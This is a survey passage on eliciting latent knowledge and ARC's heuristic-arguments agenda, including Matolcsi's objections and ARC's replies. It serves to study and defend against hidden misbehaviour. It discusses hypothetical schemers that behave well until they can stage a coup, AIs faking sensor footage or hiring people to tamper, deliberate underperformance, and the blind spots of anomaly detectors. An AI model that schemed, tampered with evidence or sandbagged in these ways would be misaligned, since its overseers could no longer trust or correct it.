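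In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) argue that if a few turns of prompting can make a test model reveal what it knows, a method's success reflects the model's weakness more than the method's strength. A failure is equally uninformative if the model has lost the knowledge. They therefore want test models that keep their knowledge, resist attempts to extract it, and withhold it only where the overseer could not have found the answer alone.

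Their own test uses security flaws in computer code. The unmodified larger model found about 71 percent of the harder flaws, while the smaller model overseeing it found about 8 percent. This reproduces the gap in knowledge that makes ELK necessary, though the researchers still had the correct answers for scoring. Their strongest test model resisted elicitation much better than earlier ones, but it withholds information deliberately, which ARC's problem doesn't require. The SmartVault's predictor can know about a theft and not report it, without any intention of hiding it, because its task is to forecast footage.

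Some new training methods also start from ARC's distinctions. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model under many levels of oversight, so that developers using it can ask for the answers it would give an ideal evaluator. *Split Personality Training* (2026) adds a persona to the model that reports what the model knows, instead of training a separate decoder to read its activations.

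### Whether old methods are a problem

Tom McGrath, who had studied how the game-playing system AlphaZero represents human concepts, thought that much of the work on solving ELK was not particularly useful and often reinvented existing methods. The reinvented methods he named were sparse probing and causal interchange interventions, two techniques for finding out what a network's internal activations represent.

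The experiments above give some support to this complaint. Farquhar and colleagues cite Scott Emmons's finding that principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique, is 97 to 98 percent as effective as CCS on the same pairs of texts. The best probe on the quirky models used logistic regression, another standard technique.

But in December 2021 Christiano had said that he wanted empirical tests of ARC's baseline. Such tests need models known to hold a truth they don't report, and questions whose answers would reveal a dishonest reporter, but they don't need a new algorithm. EleutherAI and Redwood supplied parts of both. The complaint therefore applies more fairly to CCS, which was presented as a new method, than to the benchmarks.

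McGrath would have preferred to turn the core of ELK into a more tractable research programme, for instance by trying to extract new scientific knowledge from models like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. That would remove a limitation of all these benchmarks, because the knowledge would be new to people and laboratory experiments could check it afterwards.

### A proof about training on feedback

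Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) kept ARC's demand for certainty. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, they proved that no feedback-based training strategy can guarantee an honest agent if the strategy depends only on the agent's behaviour, even if all the feedback during training is correct.

Friedl and colleagues use the example of an AI that answers questions about the weather from measurements of temperature, rain and wind. The developers have the same measurements but no record of sunshine, so they cannot directly check an answer about whether the sun was shining. Friedl and colleagues represent this situation as a diagram of causes and effects, in which the training objective can depend only on what the developers observe. They call an agent robustly capable if it does as well as possible on that objective under any change to the environment.

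An agent that simulates the developers' evaluation can meet this demand, because the evaluation is what the objective rewards. An honest agent may do equally well throughout training, so a strategy that treats all robustly capable agents alike may produce the simulator instead. Correct feedback can reward honest answers in some circumstances, but it cannot ensure that the agent generalises honestly.

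ARC had told contest entrants that better training data would probably not be enough, and this result makes that suspicion precise. It does not rule out strategies that use a model's internals, as probes do, and it includes no estimate of how often ordinary training would produce the simulator. The benchmarks can help with that estimate only where researchers can tell an honest answer from one that merely satisfies the evaluator, which they can't do in ARC's hardest cases.

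## David Matolcsi's objections to the heuristic-arguments work and ARC's answers

David Matolcsi, a mathematician, worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025. Later in 2025 he published three posts explaining why he doubted ARC's full plan. They cover the search for explanations, mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) and low probability estimation (LPE). ARC supported him in writing them and recommended them to its readers in *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*.

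Matolcsi reported that ARC's researchers usually gave the ambitious version of the plan a 10 to 20 percent chance of success, and that his own estimate was much lower. In *If you don't believe in your work, consider looking for other options*, he wrote that either the research was fundamentally unsound or he had failed to grasp some of its basics in 15 months at ARC. An ARC colleague replied that he might only be missing finer details deep in the argument. Matolcsi disagreed, because friends who knew nothing about ARC had asked him questions he couldn't answer within minutes of hearing about the work.

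Some of Matolcsi's doubts concerned ARC's earlier papers. He doubted the no-coincidence principle, though he thought it might be true. He was more worried about the formal language that ARC wanted for heuristic arguments, since mathematicians have used such arguments for a very long time and nobody has created a formal language for them. He thought that *Formalizing the presumption of independence* had made little progress towards one, and ARC had since given that goal a lower priority. Outside ARC, John Dunbar and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson took up the computational version of the no-coincidence principle in 2025, proposing wide neural networks as a baseline for it.

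### Which facts need explaining

In *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, ARC had already called finding explanations the natural candidate for the main technical risk in its plan. Matolcsi's first post gave a reason to think that the goal itself was unclear.

GPT-2, an early language model, continues "Barack" with "Obama". The 2008 election and the events that led to it could explain this pairing, but that history isn't inside the model. ARC treats the pairing as an empirical regularity, a fact the model learned from data that has no further explanation inside it. But if ARC also accepted "the model behaves well whenever we ask it to" as a regularity, the explanation would be useless for alignment, because a deceptive model would fit that description too.

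In 2025 ARC did not plan to draw a sharp line between the two. It hoped to find a way to score explanations by quality and have an automated search improve that score within a fixed computing budget. The search would have to use that budget on the facts that matter, which is the problem of capacity allocation.

Matolcsi illustrated the problem with a model that has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has not learned a theory connecting them. By most standards, an explanation that derives both facts from gravity is better than one that lists them separately. A search that rewards better explanations might therefore use its compute to rediscover Newton's theory, which the model never used. This could take far more compute than training the model did, and the search might run out before it found anything related to deception.

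Matolcsi also thought it wouldn't help to explain only the model's own reasoning and ignore its picture of the world, since the two are probably hard to separate and a model may have many habits whose causes it doesn't represent, just as people have habits whose causes they don't know. ARC had also considered working backwards from a slow but trusted catastrophe detector to find the parts of the model that affect whether the detector fires. Matolcsi said nobody had a plan for doing this.

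Explanations that refer to goals raise a similar difficulty. People can expect a shop to have food without knowing how it gets there, because competent employees have the job of stocking it. An explanation of a complex AI's success will probably need some steps like this. But "a competent AI wants the cameras to show a diamond" is true both of an AI that guards the diamond and of one that fakes the footage.

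### The replies of 2025

Mark Xu compared the search for explanations to ordinary training, in which a language model memorises that "Obama" follows "Barack" but learns a general rule for falling fruit. Nobody programs that difference. It arises as gradient descent, the standard training procedure, reduces the model's errors. Xu hoped that a suitable score would lead to an explanation that treats as basic only what the model itself treats as basic. Intentional deception would not be among those facts, because the model has reasons for it.

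Matolcsi was not persuaded. He accepted that training finds a useful balance between memorising and generalising, perhaps because it favours simple models, but he objected that a simple model can still be a schemer, one that behaves well only until it can safely stop. The search for explanations would have to uncover scheming reliably, even when this didn't make the explanation simpler, while ignoring other facts that don't affect the model's performance. He saw no reason to expect one score to achieve both.

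Another ARC researcher defended a more modest goal, a formal framework for heuristic arguments good enough to apply convincingly to neural networks, and argued that it would probably be useful for something even if MAD and LPE failed. Matolcsi replied that the framework would still have to deal with empirical regularities. After discussing this with others, the researcher conceded that no realistic alignment application could avoid them, because any model that poses a serious alignment problem will have learned from real data. The researcher still thought empirical regularities would be easier to deal with once ARC had a working notion of explanation.

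One reader asked whether ARC could avoid real data by making the whole problem formal. Under this proposal, a second network would generate the inputs from random numbers and a third would judge whether each output was catastrophic, which would make the catastrophe rate a purely mathematical quantity. Matolcsi answered that the network generating the inputs would have learned from real data, so the same regularities would reappear inside it.

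### The reply of 2026

The fullest answer came in a 2026 comment by someone who had just returned to ARC, almost certainly Christiano. He agreed that the old plan had been worrying, because ARC had expected to treat even some logical facts as empirical regularities, such as the rule that a queen in chess is worth nine pawns. If that rule needed no explanation, it was hard to say why "the model tells the truth" would need one.

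ARC now aims to explain everything in a purely computational system, taking only facts about the input data as given. It should be able to work out how much losing a queen reduces a chess program's chance of winning against a particular opponent, and its answer should be more accurate than one found by playing games and counting the results.

Christiano described a family of estimators G_m(X | π), where X is the quantity to estimate, π is an explanation and m is the computing budget. If X comes from a random network, π can be empty. For a trained network with a trillion parameters, ARC hopes for a single π of about the same size that helps answer typical questions about that network. A very specific question may need extra advice roughly as long as the question itself.

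ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example of what belongs in the explanation π and what the estimator must compute. A circuit takes 100 input bits, but its output depends only on the first ten. By chance, it outputs 1 for 49 percent of the 1,024 possible settings of those ten bits. The fact that only ten bits matter belongs in π. The 49 percent has no deeper cause, so it is left out of π, and the estimator uses its allotted computation to check the 1,024 cases.

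Christiano therefore thought the search for π no longer needed capacity allocation. He thought it should capture all the structure the network learned and leave the estimator to compute any number of unimportant details when someone asks about them.

He acknowledged that capacity allocation remains a question when ARC decides which facts about the data to model. His answer was to prefer simple facts. The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack", for example, takes up very few of a model's parameters. The claim that the model always behaves well is about as complicated as the model itself, so a system that prefers simple facts would not adopt it as a starting point. Facts about tools, such as the reliability of a calculator, would also come from data. If an AI builds another AI, ARC's methods would not guarantee that the new one is aligned.

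This reply answers the objection that ARC had no principled way to decide what to explain and what to accept without explanation. The queen's value and the model's honesty now both need an explanation. But Matolcsi's gravity example still applies when ARC models the data. Christiano expected that learning whatever is needed to predict the AI's performance would capture at least everything the AI could have learned about its environment. Matolcsi feared that ARC would have to learn much more than that, and ARC has not yet tested how much work this would take.

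Christiano acknowledged that the change also makes the first part of ARC's task harder. In the discussion of *Returning to ARC*, he wrote that ARC could not yet explain even the simplest networks, and that explaining AlgZoo, a collection of tiny networks trained on simple algorithmic tasks, would be a huge milestone. The advantage is that ARC can no longer excuse a failure on such a network by calling the unexplained part an empirical regularity. Christiano gave ARC about a 10 percent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers unnecessary. He thought that if the approach was going to fail, there was a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

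Matolcsi thanked him for the update but said he was no longer close enough to the work to respond in detail.

### Nanobots and the usual reason

Mechanistic anomaly detection needs a way to decide whether a model produced an output for its usual reason. In his second post, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, Matolcsi imagined a robber who sends a swarm of nanobots to steal a diamond from a vault. The AI guarding the vault builds its own swarm and shoots the robber's down, and the diamond falls back into place. Nothing like this happened in training, so a detector might raise an alarm even though the AI did its job honestly.

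ARC agreed that such false alarms would happen. Matolcsi feared they would be constant, set off by something as ordinary as an unfamiliar drill. His colleagues expected them only in stranger cases. He doubted the disagreement mattered much, since nobody had an algorithm to test.

ARC's proposed remedy relies on tampering being fragile. If you delete half of a tampering AI's actions, one camera may show a diamond while another shows an empty pedestal. Deleting half of an honest AI's actions may let the robber get away with the diamond, but the cameras will still agree. Redwood used a similar clue in its benchmark, where it trained probes on cases in which only some of the checks passed.

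But an AI could hire people to do the tampering. Deleting half of the steps in hiring them would probably leave either a successful fake or no fake at all. ARC proposed deleting parts of the explanation instead, such as the fact that the hired people will reach the second camera. Matolcsi never understood how that would work. An honest AI's success also depends on facts such as gravity staying constant, and he did not know whether deleting one of those would make the predicted footage inconsistent.

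The test can also flag an honest AI. Suppose the robber attacks the cameras and the AI defends all of them. If half of the AI's actions were removed, the robber would control only some of the cameras, so their footage would conflict. ARC acknowledged this weakness and had no solution.

ARC often studied an easier version of mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD), in which a slow, trusted model defines the right answer and a fast, untrusted model has learned to give the same answers. The detector must flag when the fast model is about to give a different answer, without running the slow one. In Matolcsi's counterexample, the fast model was a strong chess network and the slow model was a search of every line of play. They often choose the same move, but he could not imagine matching the network's internal activations to parts of the search, so he saw no way to use the search to detect when the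 network was losing on purpose.

Christiano's later comments on chess programs suggest a way around this. He wanted an explanation good enough to estimate a program's chance of winning from a given position. If the program stopped trying, the estimate would fall, even though the estimator had no concept of "trying". Similarly, one could estimate how likely an investigation of some incident would be to find something horribly wrong. This wouldn't work for a takeover so well hidden that no investigation would find it. Christiano said that ARC would then have to return to the causes behind what people observe, which MAD was supposed to deal with.

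Matolcsi also questioned whether mechanistic anomaly detection would catch a schemer, a model that behaves well in training because that helps it gain power later. When such a model turns on people, it also does so to gain power, so in that sense its reason hasn't changed. Defining the reason more narrowly might catch the betrayal, but would also bring back the false alarms.

The steps of the computation can change even if the goal doesn't, as in Xu's example of a model that checks the date. But harmless novelty also changes some steps, and ARC has not said which changes should count as anomalies. ARC's 2026 overview acknowledges that its author could not begin to say how MAD would work and did not think anyone else at ARC could spell it out, though many colleagues were still optimistic. Nobody had turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture.

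### Estimating what never shows up

To argue against LPE, Matolcsi used an old example of Christiano's. RSA-2048 is a published 617-digit number whose two prime factors nobody knows. A schemer could behave well until it sees the correct factors, which it can check by multiplying them, and then attempt a coup. Testers can't include the factors in their inputs beforehand, and a random guess of the right length would have roughly a 1 in 10³⁰⁸ chance of being one of them. Even a perfect estimate of the risk would be so small that training against it would get "lost in the noise", as Matolcsi put it in his third post. ARC accepted that it would need a more sophisticated version of LPE.

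A more ordinary problem is that properties of real inputs may be correlated in ways the model's weights don't record. Suppose a model misbehaves only when a prompt is extremely untrue, unkind and unnecessary, and that each property appears in 2 of every 10,000 prompts. Multiplying the three probabilities gives 8 in a trillion, but the true chance could be higher if unkind prompts also tend to be untrue.

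ARC answered that it needs to know such probabilities only as well as the model does. Matolcsi said that he had tried for a year to understand this and still couldn't explain it. He thought that if it meant extracting a schemer's own estimate of when its chance would come, ARC would again face the original ELK problem.

His largest doubt was whether LPE works at all. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* had tested it on three small language models with one, two and four layers. The task was to estimate how often a model would choose a particular next token (a word or part of a word) when its input was a random string, such as Python code or Spanish words. The researchers picked tokens whose probabilities, measured with about 4.3 billion samples, were between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times.

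ARC's method splits the model's final activations into two uncorrelated parts and treats them as independent. It can then pair the first part of any sample with the second part of any other, which turns 65,000 samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The competing methods used importance sampling, which draws inputs that make the rare token more likely and then corrects for that bias.

The researchers scored an estimate q of a true probability p by p/q − ln(p/q) − 1, which is zero for a perfect estimate. The average scores were:

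| Method (lower is better) | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| ARC's method | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, each token chosen separately | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, tokens chosen together | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

ARC's method did worse than both kinds of importance sampling at every size. More samples helped only up to a point and never closed the gap, so the problem was the assumption of independence. Matolcsi called this a negative result for ARC's ideas, though not a conclusive one. That seems fair, since the experiment tested only one simple use of the presumption of independence. It also didn't test cases where importance sampling can't feasibly find inputs that produce the rare output, such as when the model scrambles its input like a cryptographic hash function. In those cases, treating the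 scrambled output as random gives a good estimate without a search.

### Matching random sampling

In 2025 ARC turned to a more precise goal, the matching sampling principle. It states that every kind of network has a mechanistic estimator that, given a short enough explanation, is at least as accurate as random sampling with the same amount of computation. Running the network on 1/ε² random inputs gives an expected squared error of ε² times the variance of its output, so the estimator has to achieve an error at least that low in about the same time.

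ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", only a rule against assuming that unseen cases resemble sampled ones. Suppose an explanation suggests that a network's average output is 0, and the network then returns 1 on a hundred inputs. Sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimator would use 1 for those hundred inputs and keep the estimate of 0 for all the others until an explanation justified a different one. ARC intends this rule to guard against a model that behaves well only on the inputs people test.

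An explanation could satisfy a simple version of the principle by just stating the right answer. ARC therefore requires the estimator to use the same explanation to answer randomly chosen questions about the network. A stronger version adds that finding the explanation should take at most a constant multiple of the network's training time.

The main result so far is for multilayer perceptrons, basic networks that repeatedly multiply their inputs by weights and apply a simple function to each result. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for estimating the average output of such networks when the weights are random and the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve. The method starts with the distribution of the inputs and, without running the network on any of them, calculates how each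 layer changes the distribution's average, spread and correlations, and then its finer departures from a bell curve.

For a network of fixed depth and width n, they proved that their method can reach a given small error about n times faster than sampling. The proof covers networks whose simple function is a polynomial. In experiments on a more common type of network with width 256, the advantage was about a thousandfold with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times with four. With eight, the most detailed version of the method did worse than sampling. These figures count arithmetic operations. The method often takes longer to run than sampling because ARC did not seriously try to optimise the code.

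Wu and colleagues also tested their method on rare events, using networks with four hidden layers. With about as much computation as 5,695 samples would take, it estimated probabilities near 1 in 570,000 with an error below 30 percent. It beat every alternative they tried until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times too small for sampling to detect.

This is much better evidence for LPE than the 2024 experiment was. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes mechanistic methods ARC has found that compete with sampling on several other random problems, and ARC has opened a public contest to improve its estimators for random networks. But a random network has learned nothing, so it lacks the structure and the empirical regularities that Matolcsi was worried about.

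The current method doesn't track particular departures from the bell curve that training makes important. ARC hopes to find them by watching the network train instead of inspecting it afterwards, because cryptography suggests that someone could disguise a finished network so well that nobody could learn more from its weights than from its behaviour. According to ARC's 2026 overview, this part of the plan contains many half-baked thoughts, ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example, and continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".

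ARC has spent very little time on real data. No estimator can deduce how often people ask for homework help instead of relationship advice, so ARC accepts that it must learn such facts from samples. Training may have shaped a model's weights to fool people, but ARC considers sampling from the world safe because nothing has shaped the world that way, unless somebody has tampered with the data. In the simplest case, the inputs follow a bell curve whose average is unknown. ARC would estimate that average from samples and then calculate the network's expected output mechanistically, which is somewhat more accurate than running the same samples through the network. It has not yet worked out the method for anything as complex as the questions people ask a chatbot.
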